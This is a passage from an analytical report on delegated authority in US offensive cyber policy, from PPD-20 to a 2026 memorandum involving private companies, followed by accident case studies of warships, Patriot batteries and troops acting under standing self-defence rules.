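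When everyone must agree, one doubtful department can hold up an operation. In Aambø's voting model, such a rule blocked more than half of sound actions. Real departments negotiate instead of voting once, so they probably block fewer sound actions but take longer to decide. In 2016, for example, Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, wanted to remove Islamic State propaganda from servers in several countries. The *Washington Post* later reported that officials argued over whether to tell those countries' governments first.

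The directive also let the defence secretary act in an emergency without the president's approval, to stop an attack that was under way or imminent, if there was no time to ask. The attack had to threaten lives or do lasting damage to essential government functions, critical infrastructure or military missions. Ordinary network defence and law enforcement had to be too weak or too slow. The response had to be non-lethal, no larger or longer than necessary, and unlikely to cause any of the consequences that normally required the president's approval. The secretary then had to notify the president as soon as feasible.

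This exception in PPD-20 was pre-delegation in the strict sense, but it was much narrower than Eisenhower's. A defence secretary who could not reach the president could not knowingly risk a single death, whereas a Cold War commander in the same position might have destroyed a fleet. There is no public sign that any secretary used the exception. The later complaints about PPD-20 make most sense as complaints about the slow approval of planned operations, because the exception already covered attacks that would be over before anyone reached the president.

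### What NSPM-13 changed

Trump signed NSPM-13 in August 2018. The text has never become public, so outsiders know it only through officials' remarks. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, gave the fullest official description in a 2020 speech. CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops* quotes him as saying that the memorandum allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for "time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace".

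Lin reports that a member of the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers, said that whoever held the delegated authority could make both the approval and the coordination decisions that would otherwise belong to the National Security Council, the White House body that brings the departments together. Coordination means deciding whom to consult about an operation and when the consultation is over. Under PPD-20, a department that disagreed could keep the discussion going, but once the Pentagon ran the process, it could listen to an objection and then go ahead. The *Washington Post* reported in 2022 that the Pentagon could override the State Department without explaining why and without the White House knowing.

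That is a large transfer of power, though people who worked with the memorandum say it had limits. The Joint Staff official said that some decisions were "always going to stay at the presidential level". Sean Plankey, who served on Trump's National Security Council staff, told CyberScoop that people often wrongly thought the Pentagon could now act unilaterally. Gary Corn, the former Cyber Command lawyer who criticised the military's self-defence rules, said the Pentagon reviewed every proposed operation to make sure it was legal.

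These assurances leave most of the authority unexplained. The defence secretary holds it, but the public does not know what conditions must be met before the secretary may use it, what effects an operation may have or whether the authority expires. It is also unclear how far down the chain of command the secretary may delegate it. An official called the limits "well-defined" but did not disclose them.

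John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, blamed both sides for the trouble that led to the memorandum. In his memoir he wrote that the process between departments was "frozen solid" because Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and others wanted to keep a stranglehold on the Pentagon. He also complained that the Pentagon wanted no oversight from anyone, including the White House, and that its all-or-nothing approach infuriated everybody else. His account supports the claim that the old process was slow, but it also raises doubts about giving control of the new one to a department that, by his telling, did not want to be supervised.

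### Congress adds a legal basis

The National Defense Authorization Act that Trump signed the same month, August 2018, contained two provisions that made cyber operations easier to approve.

One dealt with secrecy. Under American law, the president must approve covert action in a written finding and report it to the intelligence committees. Covert action means secret activity abroad that the government does not intend to acknowledge, and traditional military activities are exempt. Lawyers had disagreed about which category secret cyber operations belonged in, and the act classed clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities. *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) reports that Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's top civilian official for cyber policy, still dates the department's present approach to that change.

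The other provision, on what the act called active defence, applies if the president or the defence secretary determines that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace against the American government or people. The act counts attempts to influence elections as part of such a campaign. Cyber Command may then receive authority to take "appropriate and proportional action" in foreign cyberspace to disrupt, defeat and deter the attacks.

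The trigger here is a campaign, which can last for years, so one determination can support many operations. This saves time in much the same way as declaring a force hostile under the rules of engagement. But the determination may rest on evidence from long before a particular operation, and the act set no expiry date for determinations.

Mark Montgomery, who helped write the legislation as a Senate staff member, told CyberScoop that operational decisions had been very slow before these changes. According to Forrester's *White House Announces The 2026 Cyber Strategy For America*, the act, that year's Pentagon cyber strategy and the strategy's doctrine of "defend forward" together enabled more aggressive operations against foreign infrastructure. Defend forward means confronting attackers near where their operations start instead of waiting for them to reach American networks.

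### Whether the new authority worked

In the best-known operation from this period, around the congressional elections of November 2018, Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that ran fake American accounts on social media, as the *Washington Post* reported the following February. Supporters of the new policy treated the operation as an early success.

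The operation is weak evidence for delegation. Trump said in 2020 that he had launched the attack himself, and if he did, it did not depend on letting somebody else decide. It was also not an emergency, because the date of the election had been known for years. The government had time for a long approval process, though perhaps not for one in which any department could block the plan indefinitely.

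The effect is also hard to judge. The attack may have kept the company from posting for a day or two, but that doesn't show that the posts would have changed any votes, or that the attack discouraged Russia from trying again. General Paul Nakasone, who then led Cyber Command, told senators in 2021 that his forces had conducted more than two dozen operations against foreign threats to the 2020 election. That count shows that the command had become busy, but not how many of the operations achieved anything.

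Even a clear rise in successful operations after NSPM-13 replaced PPD-20 would be difficult to attribute to the new policy, because so much else changed in 2018. Cyber Command became a full combatant command, on the same level as those for Europe or the Pacific. Its teams reached full strength, and it had a new strategy and new legal authority.

Most of the people who describe the successes wrote the policy or carried it out. They know the most about it, but they also choose what to make public, which makes their claims hard to check. More recently, for example, Trump and others said that a cyber attack had caused power cuts in Venezuela during the American operation to seize Nicolás Maduro, the country's president. Experts told CyberScoop that cyber operations might have played a part, but that the visible physical attacks alone could explain the cuts.

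Failures would be just as hard to see. An ally that discovers Americans have been inside a server on its territory may complain privately or share less intelligence. Montgomery told CyberScoop that only a failed operation would reveal whether new restrictions had gone too far. Likewise, too much freedom might look like a success until an operation goes badly wrong.

### The 2022 dispute over other people's countries

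NSPM-13 stayed in force after the president who signed it left office, as Eisenhower's nuclear instructions had. Kennedy left those instructions unchanged, but President Joe Biden's White House began a review in 2022 that aimed to reduce the Pentagon's authority.

Much of the argument concerned what officials call third-party notification. Suppose Russian hackers are attacking American companies through a rented server in an uninvolved country whose government may not know about it, and Cyber Command wants to disable the server. Someone has to decide whether to warn that government, and the State Department wanted more say in the decision than the Pentagon had been giving it.

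Those who wanted to keep NSPM-13 unchanged worried most that each additional official who had to agree could delay an operation, and that any foreign government that heard of it in advance might leak the plan. Corn objected to sending each case to the National Security Council, because then "you're basically undermining the objective of delegation", but he did not object to notification in all cases. Nakasone warned Congress that significant changes could affect what his command needed to do.

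Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, co-chaired with Senator Angus King the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to recommend a national cyber strategy. Lin quotes Gallagher warning more specifically against adding oversight and advice from other departments "in the midst of the execution phase". A team that has already entered a network risks discovery while it waits, so an objection that would be easy to handle during planning could ruin the operation if raised later. This is a good argument for consulting other departments early, but not for leaving them out.

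The two co-chairs also feared that the administration meant to limit the defence secretary's freedom to plan and conduct offensive operations. Supporters of delegation thought this freedom would deter hostile governments, which would attack less if they expected a quick response. That is plausible, since NSPM-13's existence is public, but its terms are secret, so a government deciding whether to attack has to guess how fast the Pentagon can respond. No public evidence shows that Russia, China or anyone else held back because of the change.

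Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in Obama's White House, told CyberScoop that speed was only one consideration. A country may believe that the United States has violated its sovereignty, and other governments can claim the right to do whatever Washington does. He also distinguished physical destruction from temporary interruption. Daniel thought that a broader and more senior group should review operations that were riskier, more destructive or more likely to set a precedent.

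Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation, said allies worried about being dragged into a confrontation because Cyber Command had acted on their networks. He put France at the top of the list of those that had pushed back, and said many allies did not understand the limits of American strategy. Some of that confusion presumably arose because the United States kept NSPM-13 secret and so could not reassure allies by explaining those limits.

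Both sides were describing real problems, but the problems fall on different departments. The Pentagon gets the blame if an operation fails because approval came too late, while an ambassador has to deal with the consequences if it angers an ally. Each department therefore has a reason to underweight the other's problem. Only the White House is responsible for both results, so it should be kept informed.

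### A duty to explain

The compromise that emerged in May 2022 left the final decision with the Pentagon in most cases. According to the *Washington Post*, whose account Lin summarises, the Pentagon would have to keep the State Department and the White House informed of Cyber Command's reasons for going ahead over an objection. The State Department would also be better able to monitor and comment on third-party notifications.

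| | PPD-20 | NSPM-13 as first applied | The 2022 compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The State Department objects | The objection can prevent consensus | The Pentagon can override it | The Pentagon can override it |
| Explanation | Part of the discussion | None necessary | The State Department and the White House receive the reasons |
| The White House's chance to intervene | Built into the process | It may not know about the disagreement | It knows and can step in |

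Requiring the Pentagon to explain an operation takes much less time than requiring it to get agreement. The Pentagon needs reasons anyway, and it can send them while preparations continue. Having to explain also gives officials a reason to take objections seriously, since people who can stop the operation will see a weak explanation. But this works only if the White House gets the explanation early enough to act on it, not a minute before the operation begins. And if White House staff intervened in every disagreement, they would gradually bring back the old process.

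Two sources told CyberScoop that both departments felt they had won important parts of the fight. These accounts came out before Biden signed the changes, and the revised text is secret, so nobody outside government can check how it has worked in practice.

Lin thought the debate had started from a false choice between White House approval of every cyber operation and complete freedom for the Pentagon. He argued that only the president should order a nuclear strike, because any use of nuclear weapons could lead to a much larger war, and the country's highest elected officials should weigh that risk. The effects of cyber operations, by contrast, range from barely noticeable to very serious, and the attacker has considerable control over them, so only a few operations need the president's attention.

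He proposed that the new policy include published examples of operations that would and would not need the president's explicit approval. Approval would be required for an operation that might affect another country's nuclear command system, but not for one against a satellite, unless the satellite was part of that system. These examples would have informed allies and the American public without revealing any particular plan.

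The proposal depends on predicting effects correctly. A team might intend to switch off one server and find that a hospital or a military headquarters also relied on it. The people who make the prediction usually want the operation to go ahead. PPD-20 had the same problem, because the department that proposed an operation also judged whether its consequences were serious enough to require the president's approval. A published list of examples would at least make it harder to describe an obviously dangerous operation as routine.

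### Congress waits to see the memorandum

Lawmakers passed the 2018 act without knowing how the president would use it, and the White House then refused to show them NSPM-13. Leaders of both parties on the House Armed Services Committee asked for the memorandum in early 2019 and gained access in early 2020, about a year and a half after Trump signed it.

The defence act of December 2019 changed the law to require the defence secretary to notify the armed services committees within 15 days after a president delegates their authority over cyber operations. The secretary must also report plans approved under that authority, including their military objectives and the countries where forces may carry out the plans.

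From that list, the committees, but not the public, get answers to some of the questions that official statements about NSPM-13 left open. Reporting does not slow an operation down, because the report can come afterwards. Members of Congress can't easily tell the public if they think a secret authority is too broad, so the reports are most useful to a committee willing to press the Pentagon in private or change the law again.

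### Companies join in: the August 2026 memorandum

Trump's second administration has expanded who may carry out cyber operations. In March 2026 it released a national cyber strategy that promised to "unleash" the private sector by creating incentives for companies to identify and disrupt hostile networks, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026). The August memorandum set up a programme to carry out part of that promise. The White House published the memorandum as *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), but it has a classified annex.

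Under the programme, vetted American companies may break into the systems of foreign criminal groups to spy on them or disrupt them. The National Coordination Center, a federal office that works against cross-border crime, runs the programme under two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security.

The text requires a company to get government approval before it acts against an attacker, so a company that suffers an attack may not simply hack back. Suppose a hospital tells a security company that a ransomware gang is controlling its malicious software from a server abroad. If the company has joined the programme, it can send the Center a written proposal to disable the server. Officials then have to make sure that the operation won't interfere with the work of other departments or the intelligence agencies. If it might affect an American person, the Justice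 Department checks whether the operation needs a court's permission. The two directors must review the proposal and give the company written approval and direction "before action may be taken".

The president has therefore delegated authority to the two directors, not to the companies. The directors can now approve operations that might otherwise need a decision from much higher up. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would count as a use of force under international law. The public text doesn't identify who, if anyone, can approve those. A company may suggest targets but has no standing authority to choose them.

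The wording could cause trouble because it doesn't make clear when both directors must agree. Each director may approve operations by personnel of his or her own department after "coordination" with the other, and the argument over NSPM-13 showed that coordination can mean much less than consent. But the rule about companies requires "the Program Executive Directors" to review every proposal and approve it in writing, which most naturally means that a company needs approval from both. The operating procedures should settle this and state what happens when the directors disagree.

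There is a legal reason for controlling the companies so closely. American law prohibits breaking into other people's computers but makes an exception for lawfully authorised work by law enforcement agencies. The memorandum classes the programme as such work and requires it to comply with computer crime law. A company that chose its own targets would probably find it much harder to claim the exception.

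| | PPD-20 (2012) | NSPM-13 (2018) | August 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a routine operation | Departments, by consensus | The defence secretary, within secret limits | Directors from Justice and Homeland Security |
| Who carries it out | Government agencies | The military | Federal personnel and vetted companies |
| What needs a higher decision | Operations likely to have serious consequences | A secret list | Operations likely to kill or seriously injure, or to amount to a use of force |
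| Advance authority to act | For defence in an emergency | For "time-sensitive" military operations | None for companies |
| What the public can read | The leaked text | Officials' descriptions | Everything except the annex |

### What a company does when it sees an attack coming

The programme can do little against an attack that will be over in minutes. If a company is watching a criminal network and discovers an imminent attack on critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, it must immediately notify the Center, which then notifies the Justice Department. Nothing in the public text lets the company disrupt the attack first and seek approval afterwards, even if it already has access to the machine that will launch it.

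This choice is cautious, and the attack will probably succeed before approval arrives. But acting on a false alarm could do a lot of harm, because the machine may be in another country and may belong to someone innocent. The company could still warn the power company and help it lawfully defend its own network, which the memorandum leaves companies free to do. Containing the attack this way will often be quicker than attacking a foreign server.

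The one standing instruction that companies can follow without approval is to stop. A company must cease an operation that goes beyond its approved limits, for instance because it has reached a computer in the United States by mistake. It must then limit its use of any information it has collected and tell the Center. It must also report at once if it comes to believe that an approved operation may kill someone or amount to a use of force. It makes sense to give the person closest to the operation more freedom to stop than to start, because stopping by mistake usually wastes an opportunity, while continuing by mistake can harm a stranger. However, abandoning an operation halfway might leave a system damaged, and the directors would do well to plan for that in each approval.

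The rule for identifying targets is less cautious. The programme covers foreign criminal groups but not those that are part of a foreign government or work wholly under its direction. When the connection is uncertain, officials must assume that a group is independent "unless clear intelligence exists". The 1958 nuclear draft instead assumed that unidentified submarines were linked to a hostile government, but both assumptions settle doubt in favour of acting. If a gang turns out to work for an intelligence service, its government may see the operation as an attack by the United States. The need for written approval gives officials a chance to look for that connection, but the assumption lets them proceed if they don't find one.

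### Objections to the programme

The government argues that American companies offer "scale, speed, and capacity" that it lacks. Companies could supply more skilled people, who could prepare more operations at once. Individual operations may not move any faster, though, because each one still needs approval from two directors. If companies send hundreds of proposals, the directors will either hold them up or start approving ones they have barely read. The memorandum partly allows for this by calling for standard templates and for automation "wherever appropriate", but the directors must still review each proposal themselves.

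Bailey argues in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble* that executives at firms large enough to make a difference are unlikely to take part if it means accepting legal and operational risks that the government has not properly defined. An American official's approval may protect a company at home, but it doesn't change the law of the country where the targeted server is. Employees could face arrest when they travel, and criminals could retaliate against the company's customers. If Bailey is right, the programme could end up with smaller firms that have less to lose but may not be the best able to avoid mistakes.

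Participating companies may sign contracts with other businesses and use the threat information they receive to propose operations, so a company could have a paying customer who wants a particular gang disrupted. The procedures must require companies to disclose these contracts, and the government may demand a bond of at least $1 million, which a company would forfeit if it broke its agreement. A $1 million bond might make a small firm careful, but it would have little effect on a large one and could be far less than the damage from disabling the wrong system.

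CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* concludes that the memorandum lacks details that will determine whether the effort succeeds. The directors had 60 days, until October 11, to produce operating procedures. On October 15 the administration was still working to fill the programme's leadership posts and had not resolved how to pay or protect companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*. The directors are due to send the White House a first report in February 2027, though the memorandum doesn't require them to publish it. Both the objections and the promised benefits remain predictions until there are operations to examine.

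### The strategies of 2026

None of this settles who inside the military may approve an operation. The March national strategy was short. CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* called it more a statement of goals than a strategy and said the government was withholding a detailed implementation plan. The FBI followed in September with a strategy that aims for more frequent operations against hackers and quicker warnings to victims (DiMolfetta, *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role*, 2026).

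The Pentagon's own cyber strategy would be the natural place to explain any change in delegated authority, but it does not appear to have come out by early December. Three people familiar with it had expected it in the second week of September, according to Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026). It would be the department's first since 2023 and would turn the goals of the March strategy into military priorities.

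Officials have described three of those priorities: building cyber operations into every kind of warfare, gaining an advantage over adversaries, and reorganising the military's cyber forces. A contractor's job advertisement mentions an action plan with about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort. Sutton has also promised a "clear and specific vision" for using AI across the force, and the Army is already expanding its use of AI agents to run networks, according to DefenseScoop. It isn't clear from these previews whether the strategy would let lower-ranking commanders approve operations, or whether software could start one.

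Planning cyber operations alongside airstrikes could reduce the need for separate approvals without any new delegation. If a president approves a military campaign that includes a cyber attack on an enemy's radar network, commanders don't need to ask again before launching it. The president would have considered the attack and its risks as part of the plan. But a large plan may contain dozens of cyber attacks, and a president who approves them all at once is unlikely to examine each one closely.

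In 2018, supporters of NSPM-13 complained that approval took too long. At a conference on September 22, 2026, by contrast, Sutton said that commanders now wanted far more cyber operations than her department could provide, and that "the demand far exceeds the supply we have", as Otto reported. An official who is building up a force has good reason to emphasise a shortage. But if she is right, the military is now short of people and tools, and faster approval would mostly leave more operations waiting for a team to carry them out.

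## Accident reports and field studies: standing rules under ambiguous signals

Outsiders can barely judge how well delegated cyber authority has worked, because the operations are secret. Air defence has left a much fuller record, because when a crew with authority to fire makes a mistake, people usually die, and investigators then reconstruct what the crew saw and did. Two American warships in the Persian Gulf made opposite mistakes within fourteen months. Both captains already had the authority to defend their ships without asking a superior.

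### USS *Stark*, 1987

In 1987 Iraq and Iran were at war and attacking merchant ships in the Gulf. On the evening of May 17, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate *Stark*, which was patrolling in international waters, and killed 37 of its crew. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the official investigation, and the US Navy (2018) released a censored copy of his report.

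An American radar plane had been tracking the Mirage for about an hour. *Stark*'s own radar picked it up at 8:58. At 9:03 a petty officer asked the lieutenant in charge of the operations room for permission to send the standard radio warning. The lieutenant answered, "No, wait". At 9:05 the Mirage turned towards the ship, and nobody noticed. The pilot fired the first missile at 9:07, at about the moment the lieutenant saw the turn on radar. The crew sent their first warning at 9:08. The first missile hit at 9:09, and the second hit within 30 seconds.

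*Stark* never fired a weapon. The captain was in his cabin. The executive officer, his second in command, had come to the operations room on administrative business and was sitting at the weapons console, so an ensign had to ask him to move. The Phalanx gun's operator had gone to the toilet, and the gun was on standby.

The rules allowed the ship to act before it was hit. They included the statement "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack" and set out steps for commanders: ask the aircraft to identify itself, warn it, then do something to attract its attention. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* quotes Sharp's conclusion that the rules were sufficient for the ship to defend itself "without absorbing the first hit".

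The crew expected the Mirage to fly past, so they did not use this authority. Iraqi aircraft had flown some 330 such missions in nine months and had never attacked an American warship. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the aircraft passed over American ships every day, and operators on the radar planes labelled them "strike support" rather than hostile. The watch on *Stark* had organised itself to collect data for the routine report it would have to file afterwards. The crew did not weigh the evidence for firing because they did not think they had a decision to make.

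The crew also lost five minutes waiting for approval, even though the approval chain was very short and all on the ship. A radio warning to a harmless aircraft has almost no downside, so even a tiny chance of an attack justifies sending one. The petty officer at the radar could have had standing permission to do it. The attack was apparently a mistake, so a warning at 9:03 might have made the pilot realise what he was aiming at.

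### What changed in the rules

Four days after the attack, The Press' *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987) quoted the local American commander as saying that the rules had not changed and that his ships were "not out here to shoot down aircraft indiscriminately". A later revision clarified captains' authority to act on hostile intent and emphasised that they did not have to be shot at before responding, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). In September 1987 the United States also reissued a notice warning pilots that aircraft that ignored its ships' calls could be at risk.

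Censors have removed most of both sets of rules, so they can't be compared in detail. But the earlier rules already allowed a ship to fire first, which suggests that the revision changed what captains thought their superiors expected more than it changed what they were allowed to do. The deaths on *Stark* would have had much the same effect even if the rules had not been revised.

### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

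On July 3, 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which was flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply to use the other that equipment fell over in the operations room.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators had the ship's data tapes, which recorded what its radar measured and what appeared on the crew's screens. They could therefore compare the crew's beliefs with the information on the screens.

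| Minutes after detection | What the crew believed | Recorded altitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An unknown aircraft, assumed hostile | Just after take-off |
| 3 | An Iranian F-14 fighter | 6,000 feet |
| 4 | An F-14 that was ignoring warnings | 7,000 feet |
| 5 | The same, now 20 miles away; the captain holds fire | 10,000 feet |
| 6 | The F-14 is diving towards the ship | 11,000 to 12,000 feet, climbing |
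| 7 | An attack is imminent; the captain fires | 13,000 feet, climbing |

The first mistake involved the equipment used to read aircraft identification codes. The airliner sent a civilian code throughout. But a sailor aimed the device at the airport, which the Iranian military also used, and left it there for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away. He then saw a military code that the Americans associated with F-14s. That code probably came from an aircraft on the ground.

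The second mistake is harder to explain. A petty officer kept calling out that the aircraft was losing altitude, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. Navy doctors suggested that he was so sure it was an F-14 on an attack run that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also thought he might have confused the altitude with the distance, which was falling. The officer advising the captain on air threats had the correct altitude on his console but passed on the reports without looking at it; he said he had "no reason to doubt them."

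The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired, and had less than a minute for the final decision. Fogarty concluded that Rogers acted prudently and within the rules, given what he had been told, and recommended no change to the rules. Fogarty also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer.

Rogers's superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the American commander in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. The tapes are excellent evidence of where the airliner was, but they can't show what Rogers would have done with better information. It also matters that the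 officers who cleared Rogers served in the same military, and that Crowe placed the principal responsibility on Iran.

### Harmless or hostile until proved otherwise

Both crews faced an approaching aircraft that they could not see. The *Stark* crew treated theirs as harmless until something showed otherwise, while the *Vincennes* crew treated theirs as hostile. Neither crew got proof in time, so their initial assumptions determined the outcomes.

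The crew of *Vincennes* had reasons for their assumption. Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas during a battle in April, F-14s had recently moved there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the July 4 holiday. Fogarty also listed "the Stark incident" among the reasons for Rogers's decision. But more than 1,700 commercial flights a week passed through the area, and air corridors covered at least half of the Gulf.

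Once the crew believed the aircraft was an F-14, there was a hostile explanation for almost any sign that it was an airliner. It was in a civilian air corridor, but an attacker might hide there. It was giving off no military radar signals, but an F-14 could fly with its radar off. Even a civilian code would not have ruled out an F-14, because a fighter could send one. Each explanation was possible, but together they left the crew with no evidence that could change their minds in the time they had.

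The airliner's silence was weak evidence too. *Vincennes* sent several warnings, but more than half went out on a military frequency. The pilot was busy with the climb and two air traffic controllers, and probably wasn't listening to the civilian distress channel. Fogarty thought that even if the pilot had been listening, the warnings would not have made clear which aircraft they were for.

Telling crews to be more or less suspicious would only have traded attacks on harmless aircraft for missed threats, or the reverse, whereas better identification reduces both errors. The captain's main screen on *Vincennes* could not display altitude, and adding it could have been enough to improve identification.

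### A second person with the same information

Rogers did consult a superior. Three minutes before firing, he told the task force commander, who was on another ship, that he intended to engage an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away. The commander agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. According to the US Department of Defense, the commander had no usable live data link and could not check what *Vincennes* had told him. Nothing he knew suggested that the aircraft was an airliner.

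The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles to the east, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged that it was not a threat, partly because it would not pass close to his own ship. A sailor on *Sides* described growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft. On *Vincennes*, an officer jumped up and told the captain, Rogers, that it was possibly a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the launch went ahead.

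Delegation removes the wait for permission but does not correct a mistaken identification, and if nobody else has to agree, the decision rests on that mistake. Requiring approval would not necessarily have helped on *Vincennes*, because the task force commander, like the vice president on September 11, had no separate view of the facts. An administrator who sees only an AI defender's own summary of an alarm would be in much the same position.

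### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. The British case has the more detailed public account, in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23 when its descent matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery requested the aircraft's identification code but got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

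The British board of inquiry found many contributing causes:

- The description in the computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so it was much broader than the threat from Iraq required.
- The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded a second, unencrypted set of codes that all coalition aircraft used.
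- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it was operating on its own, with only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.
- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

The battery's crew made the decision to fire. They were supposed to be a check on the computer, but they had no wider picture of the airspace to compare with its classification. The board thought such a picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. It also found that waiting would probably have prevented the shootdown, because the Tornado's path was about to change and the computer would then have reclassified it. If the threat had been real, however, the battery could have lost its radar and perhaps its crew by waiting.

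The second aircraft was an American F/A-18 fighter, which a Patriot system misidentified as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined both shootdowns, but its full report is classified and its public summary does not reconstruct either decision. The board blamed three wider problems. The encrypted identification system worked very badly, as training exercises had already shown. Air defence units shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, the Patriot operated largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack but did not suit this war.

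The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot protection. The batteries engaged all nine and almost certainly stopped them all. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions over the same 30 days, and the batteries wrongly shot down about one aircraft for every 20,000 missions. For a crew deciding whether to fire, the relevant error rate is the share of targets that are friendly. If the nine missiles and two aircraft were all the batteries fired at, that share was almost one in five.

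The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and improving identification and communications. The improvements to identification and communications matter because having a person approve each shot would have done little to protect the Tornado if that person could see only the computer's label.

### Recent friendly fire

Better technology has not ended these mistakes. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier over the Red Sea, mistaking it for an enemy missile. Both crew members ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second F/A-18, which escaped. The Navy's investigation, published in December 2025, criticised the ship's lack of training with the rest of the carrier group and said that people on board had not challenged the decision forcefully enough. Colleagues in the room had also failed to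 prevent the mistake on *Vincennes*.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. There is a fuller public record of how the mistake happened in the *Gettysburg* case than in this one.

### Hostile intent in Afghanistan

Soldiers in Afghanistan had to judge the intentions of people on foot, who might be farmers or fighters, without the kind of measurements a ship's crew can take of an aircraft's speed and height. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) examines how American, British, French and German forces made that judgement. It draws on each country's laws and policies and on more than 75 interviews, from 2012 and from 2014 to 2016, with soldiers, military lawyers and people who had observed or investigated the troops.

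The interviews and earlier investigations describe civilians who died because ordinary behaviour looked like preparation for an attack. Troops shot people digging irrigation ditches because insurgents dug holes for roadside bombs, and people who ran away during night raids because running could be a tactical move. A former senior American commander argued that a woman who shone a light at soldiers breaking into her home was showing hostile intent because she was illuminating them for the enemy.

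A British journalist was on patrol with American soldiers in Helmand when they saw a man crossing a river with a yellow jerry can. Afghans used such cans to carry water, but insurgents also made bombs from them. The soldiers shot the man on sight and later found that he had no weapon or bomb-making materials. According to the journalist, they then asked for permission to shoot whoever came to collect the body, and their superiors refused.

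This case shows the effect of an approval step unusually clearly, because the same patrol acted once without asking and once after asking. The soldiers based the first decision on what they associated with a yellow can, while the second went to someone who was not at the river and had time to think. However, the evidence is one journalist's account, and the request was so extreme that almost any superior would have refused it.

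Gaston concludes that interpreting threats broadly increased the risk to civilians, especially under the looser American idea of an "imminent" attack, which Corn criticised. One investigator told her that the American use of self-defence and hostile intent was "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012. She also cites a US Army study that found the vast majority of civilian casualties happened in self-defence situations.

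That last finding is weaker evidence than it sounds. According to Gaston, most international soldiers who fired their weapons did so after an ambush or bomb, or when facing an apparent suicide attack. If most shooting was in self-defence, most mistaken shooting would be too, even if the rules were no more dangerous than any others. A Pentagon study is more useful because it identified a specific error, mistaken perceptions of hostile intent, as a leading cause. The interviews show how soldiers reasoned, but they are not a random sample and cannot show how often that reasoning led to a death.

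Narrow rules also caused problems. Many European soldiers feared prosecution at home and held back. A British soldier said that tight limits meant "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". According to a human rights investigator, armed gangs in the Central African Republic knew that French troops could do very little and taunted them by throwing pieces of victims' flesh at them.

Practice also improved without returning to a system where soldiers asked permission for every shot. Gaston describes how experience curbed some of the broadest interpretations of what counted as a threat. But she found that self-defence shootings were harder to investigate because lawyers deferred to the soldier's perception. That makes it harder to learn from mistakes, since a soldier who sincerely misread a farmer's behaviour may have broken no rules.

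### The cases nobody investigates

All this evidence is skewed because investigations follow disasters, so they undercount the times when someone used standing authority correctly or chose not to use it. Three days before the attack on *Stark*, another Iraqi Mirage approached the destroyer *Coontz*. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that the crew asked it to identify itself, turned the ship so its weapons had a clear line of fire, put a missile on the launcher and prepared their decoys. The Mirage never turned towards them. The *Coontz* crew did what *Stark*'s should have done, but the encounter is on record mainly because *Stark* was hit soon afterwards.

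The US Department of Defense report on the airliner mentions several similar cases in passing. The day before the shootdown, the USS *Halsey* warned away an Iranian F-14 without firing. *Vincennes* itself challenged an Iranian patrol plane a few minutes before destroying the airliner, and left it alone after its crew answered that they were on a search mission and would keep clear. In April 1988 the USS *Wainwright* fired at and damaged an Iranian fighter that had ignored repeated warnings and kept approaching. The report gives only one sentence to this case, which may have been a correct use of the authority.

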